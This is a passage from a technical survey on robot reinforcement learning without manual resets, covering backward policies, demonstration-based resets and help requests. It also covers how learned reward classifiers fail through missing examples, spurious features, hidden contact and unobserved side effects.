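Leave No Trace trains a backward policy to restore the starting state. The policy's reward is hand-written, for instance the negative distance between a puck and its starting position.

The backward policy's value function also works as a safety check. Before the forward policy takes action a in state s, the system looks up Q_reset(s, a), the backward policy's estimated value after that action. If this is below a threshold, the system performs an *early abort*, canceling the action and handing control to the backward policy. If the arm is about to push the book over the back of the shelf, where the robot can't reach it, Q_reset should be close to 0, so the system cancels the push.

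Early in training, the backward policy can return only from states near the start, so the forward policy can't go far. The permitted region grows as the backward policy improves, which can make a hard task easier to learn. In a simulated peg task, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues started with the peg in the hole and had the backward policy learn to insert it. At first the forward policy could pull the peg out only slightly before an abort, so the backward policy had only a short distance to cover. As it improved, the distance grew. The backward policy learned to insert the peg, while a policy that always started with the peg outside the hole never improved.

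If the backward policy fails several times in a row, a person has to reset the scene. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many. Allowing the policy more attempts to return before a manual reset reduced the number further. On the pushing task, allowing one attempt led to 64% fewer manual resets than ordinary training, and allowing four led to about 86% fewer, though the reward fell by up to a quarter.

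All these experiments ran in simulation, and someone had to write a second reward function for returning to the start. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Reinforcement Learning with Example-based Resets*, replaced that second reward with examples of starting states. These are unusually easy to collect, because every attempt begins in a starting state that the system can record automatically. Their robot started with no examples and added one per attempt.

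The backward policy is trained with RCE, which classifies future success, defined here as being back at the start. If the policy needs T steps to return and then stays there, the classifier's odds should equal γᵀ. The abort threshold is 0.1 for most tasks, which with γ at 0.99 allows any action from which the robot can return within about 229 steps. In practice the limit is less exact, because the system compares RCE's odds with a fixed threshold even though those odds omit an unknown constant.

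The table gives the number of manual resets during training on four simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. The last column shows Leave No Trace with a reset reward of 1 at the starting state and 0 elsewhere.

| Forward task | Leave No Trace, hand-written reset reward | Examples of starting states | Leave No Trace, reset reward of 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 251 | 343 | 7,175 |
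| Removing a peg | 1,714 | 2,525 | 7,407 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 276 | 331 | 358 |
| Throwing the ball out | 359 | 1,231 | 1,527 |

On the peg tasks, examples came fairly close to the hand-written reward and were far better than the signal of 1 or 0. On the ball-throwing task they did worse than that signal, with the forward policy earning an average return of 17.8 with examples and 31.7 with the signal. The first two rows also show that an easy task can have a hard reset. Removing a peg is easier than inserting one, but it took seven times as many manual resets because the backward policy had to put the peg back in.

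Kim and colleagues also trained a real arm from scratch on two tasks: placing a peg attached to the end of the arm, and reaching a point 40 centimetres away while carrying a cup with a top-heavy stick in it. The peg task took 160 minutes of training plus 28 minutes of manual resets, and the cup task took 80 minutes plus 15. By the end, up to 90% of the robot's own resets succeeded. The robot worked from joint angles and a reading for whether the stick was still in the cup, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works from images. The robot also needed a signal from the system when it was back at the start, and the forward policy still used an ordinary reward.

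A backward policy that always returns to the same place gives the forward policy a narrow range of practice. If it always leaves the book to the left of the shelf, the forward policy never learns to approach from the right. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the three-fingered hand, using a backward policy that alternated between the goal and one other position. Performance from 15 starting positions depended heavily on which other position they had chosen, and it was hard to know in advance which would work.

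A narrow range of starting states does no harm if the robot will always start from the same place. For example, a factory robot that takes each book from the same tray can manage with one starting state. A household robot needs a wider range, because people leave books in many different positions.

### Looking for unfamiliar states

Zhu and colleagues' solution was to increase the variety of starting positions. Their system, R3L, replaces the backward policy with a *perturbation controller* that disturbs the scene. The controller gets no information about the goal or the original start. Its only reward is for reaching unfamiliar states, with unfamiliarity measured by random network distillation, the novelty bonus that Ablett and colleagues later tried with SQIL.

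The forward policy runs for a fixed number of steps, and then the perturbation controller runs for the same number. The forward policy gets its main reward from a VICE classifier trained on 200 images of the finished task, which take less than an hour to collect, and it also gets a novelty bonus. A separate network can compress each camera image into a short list of numbers to make learning easier.

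R3L was tested on three simulated tasks: sliding beads along an abacus rod, turning a valve and moving a loose object inside a box 30 centimetres square. Each method had ten training runs. R3L performed best and was the only method to solve all three tasks. The policy couldn't reliably move the loose object to the goal from new positions without the perturbation controller, and it also failed on that task without the image compression.

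On a real three-fingered hand, R3L learned the valve and bead tasks without the image compression and with no human help beyond the goal images. Its policies succeeded from nearly all the starting positions after 5 hours of training on one task and 17 on the other. Policies trained with VICE alone failed from most of them.

This is strong evidence that a robot can learn from examples of the goal without manual resets, but these tasks were unusually easy to run without resets. Beads can't leave their rod, a valve stays in place, and the simulated box kept the loose object within reach. In a larger space, most unfamiliar states are useless. A controller rewarded for novelty could earn more by carrying the book to the far end of the room or dropping it on the floor than by leaving it near the shelf.

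### Returning to states along a demonstration

Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, return the robot to states that a person passed through while doing the task. Their method, MEDAL, needs a few full demonstrations, not just examples of success. For the bookshelf, the demonstrations show the book on the table, in the gripper, in front of a gap and in place. The backward policy learns to recreate this whole range, so some attempts begin with the book just in front of the gap, where success is easy, and others begin with it on the table.

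The idea comes from a 2002 result by Sham Kakade and John Langford that limits how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is proportional to the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state to the share of attempts that start there. If the best policy spends 5% of its time with the book in front of a gap, but only 0.1% of practice attempts start there, the ratio for that state is 50. If attempts start in each state in the same proportion as the best policy visits it, every ratio is 1.

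Nobody has the best policy in advance, so MEDAL uses the demonstrations in its place. Let q(s) be the share of demonstration states that are s, and ρ(s) the share of the backward policy's states. As in VICE, a classifier C learns to tell the two sets apart. With the demonstrations as the positives, its best possible output is

C(s) = q(s) / [q(s) + ρ(s)].

The backward policy's reward is −log(1 − C). Subtracting C from 1 gives

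1 − C(s) = ρ(s) / [q(s) + ρ(s)],

so the reward is

−log(1 − C(s)) = log[1 + q(s)/ρ(s)].

It depends only on how common the state is in the demonstrations compared with the backward policy's visits.

| How common the state is in the demonstrations, compared with the backward policy's visits | C | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as common | 10/11 | 2.40 |
| Twice as common | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| Equally common | 1/2 | 0.69 |
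| Half as common | 1/3 | 0.41 |
| Absent from the demonstrations | 0 | 0 |

If the demonstrations show the book in front of a gap twice as often as the backward policy brings it there, each visit earns a reward of 1.10. The policy therefore brings it there more often, which lowers both the ratio and the reward. Once the policy visits states as often as they appear in the demonstrations, every demonstrated state earns 0.69, so the reward no longer favors one over another.

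The same formula causes trouble in VICE, because the reward for a correctly shelved book falls as the robot gets better at shelving. This fall is useful in MEDAL, because the backward policy should spread its visits over many states, so a state it already visits often enough should earn less reward.

A reward of log C would have the same end point, but it worked less well and was less stable. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier can easily tell the two sets apart early on, so C is close to 0. If C rises from 0.01 to 0.02, log C rises by 0.69, while the reward they chose, −log(1 − C), rises by only 0.01. Small errors in the classifier therefore disturb the policy much less.

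MEDAL replaces the reward only for returning to a starting state. The forward policy still uses an ordinary task reward of 1 when the object is close enough to its goal and 0 otherwise.

Sharma and colleagues tested MEDAL on three simulated tasks. In the first, a gripper had to move a mug to one of four coasters, with 12 demonstrations of the task and 12 of undoing it. In the second, a robot arm had to close a door, with 5 demonstrations of each kind. In the third, a robot arm had to pick up a peg and insert it, with 10 demonstrations of insertion and 20 of the reverse. The simulator reset the scene every 200,000 steps for the first two tasks and every 100,000 for the third, compared with every few hundred steps in ordinary training. The table gives the final policy's average return over five runs, where 1 is the maximum.

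| What happens between attempts | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (forward policy only) | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Return to the starting state, as in Leave No Trace | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Look for unfamiliar states, as in R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Return to demonstrated states (MEDAL) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Frequent resets by the simulator | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the mug and door tasks, using some method between attempts mattered more than which method was used, except that R3L did worse on the door. MEDAL clearly outperformed the other methods only on the peg task. Its score there was 0.40 with a standard error of 0.16, so the runs varied widely, and the task was still far easier with frequent resets. Without them, the arm could push the peg into places where it was hard to retrieve.

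These tests also always began from the standard starting states, which favours methods that return to those states. This explains why the narrow range of practice did so little harm here, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which began from many positions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a version of MEDAL that kept the classifier but used only examples of the starting state as positives, instead of the demonstration states. This was the only change, and the version learned more slowly than MEDAL. A person who can supply only photographs of the start can still get a working backward policy, but demonstrations also provide easier starting points between the start and the goal.

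### Learning both rewards from the same demonstrations

MEDAL++, the method described in *Self-Improving Robots*, also removes the task reward. It uses the last 20 states of each task demonstration as examples of success to train a VICE classifier for the forward policy. The earlier states train a second classifier, which rewards the backward policy for returning to them. If there are demonstrations that undo the task, their last 20 states can also be used as states to return to. Each classifier takes its negative examples from its own policy's experience, and each policy's reward is −log(1 − C), where C is its classifier's output.

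With 50 demonstrations, this gives 1,000 success states without any extra photographs. It works only if the task is complete in all of them. If the person releases the book five frames before the end of a recording, 15 of the 20 frames used as success examples show the book still in the gripper. The forward policy might then receive nearly as much reward for holding the book in the gap as for letting go.

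The real-robot tests used a single arm and four tasks. Before training, a person used a game controller to record 50 demonstrations of each task and 50 of undoing it. The robot then practised each task for 10 to 30 hours, switching every 200 steps between a policy for doing the task and one for undoing it. People reset the scene repeatedly in the first half hour, to give the robot varied data, and about once an hour after that, though at times they left it alone for several hours.

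The table compares MEDAL++ with *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions without any practice. Each figure is the success rate over 50 trials.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, from positions like those in the demonstrations | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, from other positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
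| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The second row is the best evidence that practising from varied positions helps. The grasping demonstrations all started in a small area, but the robot had practised well beyond it by the time of the test. It also learned to try again after a failed grasp, while the policy that copied the demonstrations often continued the motion with nothing in the gripper.

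The comparison does not include a robot that practised for the same time with a person resetting the scene, so it shows the benefit of practice as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of the backward policy. Both columns report the best of several saved policies, so both sets of results are somewhat optimistic. In simulation, MEDAL++ performed about equally well with the learned task reward and the true one.

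Even with a backward policy, the robot sometimes got stuck in one place because it explored poorly. The hourly resets freed it and kept its data varied. A hundred demonstrations and up to 30 hours of robot time are also a lot for one task, although most of the person's work comes before training begins.

### States the robot can't leave

If the book falls behind the shelf, the backward policy can't learn to fetch it, however long it trains. Leave No Trace tries to avoid such *irreversible states* with a safety check that aborts attempts early, and it requests a manual reset after repeated failures. But the system can't learn that a state is dangerous until it has been in that state or a similar one, and it may waste many attempts before requesting a reset. In Kim and colleagues' two tasks with cliffs, the safety check repeatedly failed to stop the running robots, so the number of manual resets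 never levelled off. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues add that some mistakes are worse than others, but their method counts a broken wine glass and a block pushed out of reach each as one manual reset.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train a separate classifier to detect when the robot is stuck. Their method, PAINT, requests help when the classifier's estimated probability that the robot can still recover drops below one half, so nobody has to watch the robot before then.

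The classifier needs labels, but asking a person about every state would be impractical. PAINT uses the fact that a robot can't recover from an irreversible state by itself. Every state after the first irreversible one must also be irreversible, so the person only has to find the first one. Suppose the robot has taken 25,000 steps since the last reset. The person checks step 12,500. If the book is still within reach, they check step 18,750 next. If it isn't, they check step 6,250. About 15 answers are enough to label all 25,000 states, and the person gives them while resetting the scene.

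PAINT also lowers the value of actions that lead to irreversible states. If r_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε a small extra penalty, such an action gets the value

(r_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

which is what the agent would earn by receiving r_min − ε forever. With r_min at 0, ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the value is −10, lower than that of any action that keeps the robot out of trouble.

The tests, all in simulation, combined PAINT with MEDAL on versions of the mug and peg tasks where the object could end up out of reach.

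| Task | Requests for help | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the mug | 80 | About 1,000 |
| Inserting the peg | 124 | About 2,100 |

This is roughly one request per 25,000 steps, and requests became rarer as training went on. Leave No Trace needed many more resets. MEDAL alone received only 10 resets and made no meaningful progress because it could not request more.

The main drawback is the number of labels. Singh and colleagues' bookshelf robot needed 75 labels to correct its reward, but here a person has to give a thousand or more just to identify when the robot is stuck. The classifier's errors also cause problems. If it classifies a stuck robot as able to recover, the robot may lose hours before anyone comes. It made the opposite error in a maze test, where it marked every area away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including areas the agent could easily have left. Xie, Tajwar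 and colleagues consider this helpful because it kept the agent on the route. For the bookshelf robot, the same error could rule out a usable gap.

### Resets in 2026

As of 2026, most of this work starts from a large pretrained policy that can already do many tasks some of the time. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the older ideas about resets still help such policies. Their simulated benchmark has 16 tasks, and in each one the robot must put an object on a plate or similar target. Several tasks share each scene, so each task starts with the objects wherever the previous one left them.

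Two pretrained policies each had a 65% success rate when the simulator reset the scene before every task. Their success rates fell to 37% and 25% with a reset after every 4 tasks, and to 0% and 2% with a reset after every 32. The objects drifted apart and eventually left the robot's reach, after which the robot could learn nothing.

Wu and colleagues easily fixed part of the problem by moving the arm back to the same pose before each task, which a robot can do without help. The pretrained policies had learned from demonstrations that nearly all began in that pose. The change raised one policy's success rate by 25 percentage points with a reset every 4 tasks and by 10 points with a reset every 32.

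They then compared several ways of dealing with the objects, with a reset every 32 tasks. A simple script checked before each task whether any object had fallen off the table or moved out of reach, and reset the scene only if one had. This raised the success rate from 14% to 64%. Training the policy itself to move objects back to the table gave no improvement. A policy that could also move them to another target failed to learn any of the tasks. Wu and colleagues explain that these extra tasks were as hard to learn as the original ones, and that the robot could get stuck while practising them too.

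The result supports PAINT's central idea that outside help is most valuable when the robot is truly stuck. It is evidence against learned resets for this kind of policy, but it is inconclusive about MEDAL because the tested versions learned neither from demonstrations of the route nor from a novelty reward. The successful script also read the objects' positions from the simulator, so using it on a real robot would require a detector for the objects or a trained classifier like PAINT's.

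Training with a reset every 4 tasks instead of before every task slowed learning, but it had one lasting benefit: the policies handled new object positions and new sequences of tasks better. This agrees with the cube-grasping results for MEDAL++.

Another approach is to leave the scene as it is and choose a task that suits it. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot able to restore any scene would already have most of the skill it is supposed to be learning. In the paper's system, FIND, a vision-language model looks at the table and identifies which of eight tasks are possible. If the cube is in the bowl, for example, the robot can practise taking it out.

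FIND favours the possible tasks that the robot does badly. Each task's weight is 1 minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum so that the weight never reaches zero. If the robot succeeds at one task 90% of the time and at another 40%, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, and it practises the second six times as often. The vision-language model also decides whether each attempt succeeded by comparing images from before and after it.

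On a real robot, the success rate across the eight tasks, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and people had to restore the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. That is more often than with MEDAL++, although FIND had to keep a table usable for eight tasks at once. Fang and colleagues also needed a policy that could already do every task to some extent, and a prewritten list of which tasks are possible in which scenes.

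Using a program to restore the scene is also an old idea, but researchers used to write the program by hand for each task. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software, produce it from a description of the task. For a robot learning to plug a graphics card into a computer, the agent's program finds the card and the slot in the camera image, checks the grip by measuring force, pulls the card out and carries it to a waiting position. If a step fails, the program tries again. This suits tasks that are much easier to undo than to do. Pulling the card out takes a firm grip, while putting it back requires the precise alignment the robot is learning.

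## What goes wrong when examples are few or unrepresentative

A robot that resets its own scene can practise for hours without anyone watching, and if its examples describe the wrong task, it will spend those hours getting better at that task. The examples may have a gap or share a coincidental feature, or the task may depend on something that no picture of the finished result can show. These faults can look the same on a graph of the reward, but they need different remedies.

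### A kind of success is missing

Suppose the person doesn't mind which way the book faces, and one shelved book in ten has its spine to the wall. Ten photographs of randomly chosen shelved books would include no examples of this kind of success 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With eighty photographs, that would happen only 0.02% of the time.

Photographs taken in one sitting aren't random draws, though, because someone who picks up the book spine outwards will probably do so every time that afternoon. If the direction never changes within a sitting, 80 photographs from one sitting miss the rare kind 90% of the time, and 80 spread over eight sittings still miss it 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Getting the risk below 5% takes 29 sittings, and one photograph from each is enough.

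The classifier may then give a low output to a book with its spine to the wall, so the policy learns to avoid placing it that way. VICE makes this worse because it labels every such placement by the robot as a negative, with no similar example to offset it. The reward can still rise normally, since the robot succeeds by placing the book the other way around. To notice the fault, someone has to look through low-scoring final states and find one they would have accepted. Singh and colleagues' questions rarely reveal it, because they concern the highest-scoring states.

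Large collections can be unrepresentative too. Lee and Wagenmaker describe many robot data sets as highly repetitive, with most recordings in some coming from a single scene, so they took at most 1,200 recordings from each. Even so, their larger model's error on one set of recordings of two-armed robots was 1.39 points, about twice its average. They don't explain why, but the result shows that an average can hide a kind of scene where the model's error is high.

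One remedy is to list the ways a finished scene may vary and photograph every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two gaps, two directions for the spine, three kinds of lighting and four arm positions make 48. Staging the examples also changes their frequencies. If the person raises the rare kind of scene from a tenth of the photographs to half, RCE will rate that kind five times as highly, because the method assumes that the person visited each state as often as the robot did.

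A set of examples can also contain every variation but lack some of the combinations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that learned from demonstrations to pull a book off a shelf. It had to pull horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred mostly against one background colour. The researchers tested the robot only against white, which usually went with horizontal pulls. A classifier trained to separate failed states from successful ones appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. Another method, Cupid, traced them to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

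### The examples share an accident

If the person took every photograph in afternoon light, a classifier can distinguish the examples from the robot's own states by the light just as well as by the position of the book. With adversarial training, the classifier becomes more likely to rely on the light once the robot starts to succeed, because only incidental differences like this still separate the two sets.

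*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a simulated arm that had to lift a red block, using 100 human demonstrations. An adversarial classifier worked well until the researchers added two other blocks that were irrelevant to the task. It then memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations and used those positions to recognise the demonstrations. The robot did much better when the researchers removed this clue by starting its practice attempts from the same positions. As in Xu and Denil's lifting test, the classifier also failed to recognise new demonstrations of the same task. Its output approached 1 on the demonstrations it had trained on but was below 0.5 on 25 new ones. Comparing its output on training and new demonstrations is an easy way to detect the fault.

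Their remedy, TRAIL, uses frames in which any difference between person and robot must be accidental. They took the first 10 frames of each demonstration and each practice attempt, before anyone had started the task. Let E and A be ordinary frames from the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, and E₀ and A₀ the early frames. The usual objective for a classifier D is

G(E, A) = Σ log D(e) + Σ log(1 − D(a)),

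where e and a are frames from the two sets. TRAIL instead maximises

G(E, A) − 1[accuracy on E₀ and A₀ ≥ ½] × G(E₀, A₀).

The bracket equals 1 when the classifier sorts the early frames at least as well as chance, and 0 otherwise. While it equals 1, training pushes the classifier to unlearn whatever it was using to tell those frames apart.

The table gives the best reward within 12 hours of training, out of a possible 200. Distorting the images means randomly changing their brightness, contrast, colour and framing. Both methods also ended an attempt once its score had stayed high for 10 steps, so that few of the robot's successes became negative examples.

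| Method | Lifting a block | Lifting with two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 115 | 5 |
| Ordinary classifier, distorted images | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL | 165 | 10 |
| TRAIL, distorted images | 155 | 180 |

Neither remedy was enough alone when the extra blocks were present. Distorting the images makes it harder to memorise them whole, but it can't hide the positions of the extra blocks without also hiding the red block's. TRAIL also succeeded when the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the robot's, a mismatch that hurt the ordinary classifier.

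In another test, Żołna and colleagues gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every frame from the robot a reward of 0, to imitate a classifier that had learned only incidental details. SQIL uses the same labels by design. The robot trained this way earned about half of TRAIL's reward on plain lifting and made no progress with the extra blocks.

TRAIL needs recordings that include the start of the task, which a set of success photographs lacks. The person could get something similar by photographing the shelf with the book still on the table, in the same light and with the arm in the same place. But this identifies only irrelevant features that are already present before the task begins. If the gripper touches the book in every success photograph, the early photographs can't show that the touch is irrelevant.

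Rewards learned from comparisons have the same problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, mistaken judgements and hidden parts of the state can all make it worse. Policies trained on such rewards tended to move into unfamiliar states, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

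*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly an image-based reward can fail. In its simulated tasks, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always the same colour in each task's training data, and the researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the learned reward preferred the right attempt in the picking task, where guessing would give 50%.

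| Training data | Usual colours | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 83% | 17% |
| Comparisons from four tasks | 87% | 53% |
| Comparisons from four tasks, with reasons | 98% | 96% |

17% is far below chance, so the model must have been choosing mostly by colour. The score in the second row is better because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so no single colour fitted all the data.

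The reasons were short sentences such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns each reason into a vector ψ, and another network turns each attempt into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Training requires the first part to explain the preference. In the version shown in the table, it also pushes the rest to contribute the same reward to both attempts, so colour can't account for the choice. With only two tasks, accuracy after the swap was 71%. In a separate test that used positions instead of images and included reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was 78%, against 54% for a model trained on one task without reasons.

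A program wrote all of these reasons, and a person might give vague or mistaken ones. Hwang and colleagues also tested only comparisons, so it isn't known how well a sentence such as "because the book is upright in a gap" would correct a classifier trained on photographs.

### Near misses are missing from the failures

A classifier trained on shelved books and books on the floor can get every training image right by checking whether the book is off the floor. It may therefore also accept a book sticking halfway out of its gap on the shelf, and the policy will learn to leave the book there if that is easier than pushing it in. The reward then rises during training while the success rate, as judged by a person, stays flat. In a recording of a single attempt, the classifier's score keeps rising after a visible mistake.

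Tian and colleagues argue that current reward models are too optimistic because robot data sets contain too few failures. Real failures take time to collect and can damage equipment, and laboratories that train robots by imitation usually discard them. To test this, they used videos of real robots that people had scored from 0 to 100, and compared three reward models:

- ReWind, trained on successful recordings and on altered versions of them that look like failures
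- GVL, which asks a general model, here GPT-5, to reason about the frames and score them
- Dopamine, the model trained to estimate progress between two images

For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether a model's total reward put the two in the same order as the person's scores. On picking up and placing objects, the models were right 72% to 77% of the time. On turning objects and pouring, accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s, and on using tools it was 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one video of a robot pouring nuts onto a plate, two of the models gave rising rewards while nuts spilled onto the table. (Adding up the rewards favours slow attempts if the videos differ in length, so some of the errors may come from the scoring.)

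The researchers then showed GVL examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as placing and pushing. For harder tasks such as pouring and using tools, GVL also needed a score for each moment of the failed attempt, and adding these scores improved accuracy by about 10%. The videos didn't come with such scores, so the researchers had GVL generate ten sets and kept those that matched people's judgments of which attempt was better.

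This supports the claims that seeing failures helps and that describing them is a poor substitute. It is weaker evidence about training, because the model's weights never changed and no robot learned from the improved rewards. The descriptions also came from people's comments on the same tasks, so the gain could be smaller on a new task.

Artificial failures are easier to produce than real ones. When Lee and Wagenmaker left out successful recordings that had been cut short and kept those with changed instructions, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.08 points. But a shortened recording of a success doesn't show a robot fumbling and reacting to its own mistake, and Tian and colleagues consider such data a supplement to real failures.

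Collections of real failures are growing. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contains 124,354 recordings across 85 tasks. For 29,500 of them, labels give the time, type and outcome of each failure, and whether the robot recovered. A reward model trained to predict both task completion and these details produced better policies on five tasks than one trained on completion alone.

The variety of failure examples matters as well as their number. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than a misplaced one, and that larger versions of a model score about the same as smaller ones. Choosing the wrong object is another error that reward models tend to miss. In *CriticHack* (2026), training on learned rewards increased both these failures and successes.

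For a single task, a person can stage the near misses, but the staged failures can share an incidental feature. If a hand is holding the book crookedly in every failure image, the classifier may learn that a hand means failure and still accept a crooked book when no hand is visible.

### The camera doesn't show what matters

A gripper closed around a book can look the same from the front as one closed just in front of it. Suppose 60 of every 100 states that look like this are real grasps. The best possible classifier outputs 0.6 for all of them. More labels from the same camera will bring its output closer to 0.6 but will never separate the two cases. If closing the gripper in front of the book is easier than grasping it, the policy will do that more often, and a frozen classifier will still output 0.6 even when none of the grasps are real.

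Contact is often hidden in this way. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave uncertain its mass, its friction and whether anything is touching it. The robot's joint readings don't reliably show whether it has grasped the object either, because a gripper can close without securing anything.

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured how well different sensors reveal failures. Two simulated arms had to pass a cube from one to the other or insert a peg in a socket. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that a simple check based on joint readings had marked as successes. According to the simulator's record, 48% of these cube attempts and 32% of the peg attempts had failed. Bedi then trained one detector on joint speeds and another on the object's position and size in the final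 image.

| Task | False successes caught from joint speeds | False successes caught from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

Failed cube attempts changed the load on the arm, which altered its movement. A badly seated peg affected the movement less. The joint detector also rejected 19% of the properly inserted pegs, compared with 1% for the image detector. Even these figures overstate how well the joint readings work, because the simulator had no sensor noise and the differences in speed were around one part in a thousand. The study shows that the best sensor depends on the task, but it covered only two tasks with one scripted controller, so it doesn't show that cameras are best in general.

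Adding a camera is the usual remedy. *WoVR+* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, and its classifiers take images from a head camera and two wrist cameras together. They don't take earlier images as input, so they can't account for an object having slipped a second ago. Once they detect a success, the reward stays on for the rest of the attempt, so one misleading view can produce reward until the attempt ends.

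An easier option is to have the robot do something that exposes the difference. It could let go of the book and move its arm away before the camera takes the image for the classifier. A book that wasn't properly in the gap would probably fall or lean, and the arm would no longer block the view.

Extra sensors make the examples harder to collect. A person can photograph a shelved book with a phone, but the photo doesn't include readings from the robot's wrist camera or force sensor. To record those, the person has to put the robot into the finished state. Each extra sensor also increases the number of accidental correlations the classifier can learn.

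Better sensors won't correct every overgenerous score. Tian and colleagues note that people judged the robot videos well without any information about force or touch. This suggests checking whether a person can recognise the failure from the same images. If so, the classifier probably needs better training data; otherwise, it needs a better view.

### The final state leaves out what happened on the way

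A photograph of a shelved book doesn't show whether the robot carried the book around a vase or knocked the vase over, unless the vase is in the picture. If it is, both the intact vase and the lighting are the same in every example, so the photographs don't show that the person wants the robot to protect the vase and ignore the lighting. Some risky behavior, such as carrying a full cup over a laptop without spilling it, leaves no trace in the final state, so someone has to watch whole attempts to catch it.

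Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, propose a way to tell the vase from the light. People were living in the room before the robot arrived, so the room's condition is evidence of what they want. If someone has walked around the room for weeks and a fragile vase in the middle is still intact, they probably took care to avoid it.

Suppose the vase would have survived with probability 0.99 if the person cared about it, and 0.3 if they didn't. If caring and not caring seemed equally likely at first, seeing the vase intact raises the probability that the person cares to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.3), or 77%. The afternoon light would be the same whatever the person wanted, so it isn't evidence about their preferences.

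The full method, reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP), considers many possible rewards. Each has the form θ·f(s), where f(s) lists features of the state, such as the number of broken vases, and θ gives each feature a weight. For any θ, the method assumes that the person usually chose actions with a high value but sometimes made mistakes. The probability of finding the room in its present state s₀ is then

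p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ),

where the sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could have led there. RLSP adjusts θ to make s₀ as likely as possible, with a mild preference for small weights. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus λ times the reward for its own task.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, comparing it with a robot that followed only the task reward and two that also received a penalty for side effects. One was penalized for any change in the features, and the other for actions that made some states harder to reach.

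| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the direct route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collect apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use a battery to keep the train running | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
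| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalised for any change immediately broke the toy train to stop it from moving. Both penalties also discouraged changes the person wanted, such as using up a battery. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the moving train that running the train was a good use for batteries.

The last row shows the main weakness of inferring preferences from the past. The person had never had a reason to walk near the distant vase, so it would have stayed intact whether or not they cared about it. The robot therefore learned nothing about the vase and broke it. When the robot didn't know where the person had started, it considered routes they might have taken past the vase, and so it avoided the vase.

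RLSP also requires a robot that knows how the world responds to every action, features chosen by hand, and an estimate of how long the person has been acting. If the estimate is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, but it infers that someone who picked only two apples in all that time can't have wanted them much. The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving things as they are, which conflicts with almost any task. For example, the robot may infer that the person wanted the book on the table because it was there when the robot arrived. The researchers dealt with this by tuning λ.

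Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, removed some of these assumptions. Their version learns the features from data and trains networks to simulate backwards from the observed state, though it still needs a simulator. They also kept the reward a weighted sum of features, because an unrestricted network could learn to reward the one state it had seen.

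The method learned to balance a simulated cheetah on one leg fairly well from a single example state. Jumping took 50 states, probably because it is hard to infer the rest of a jump from one moment in mid-air. Each state included joint speeds, which a photograph would not show. A much simpler method that rewarded similarity to the given states often did better in running tasks, though it failed completely at balancing a pendulum.

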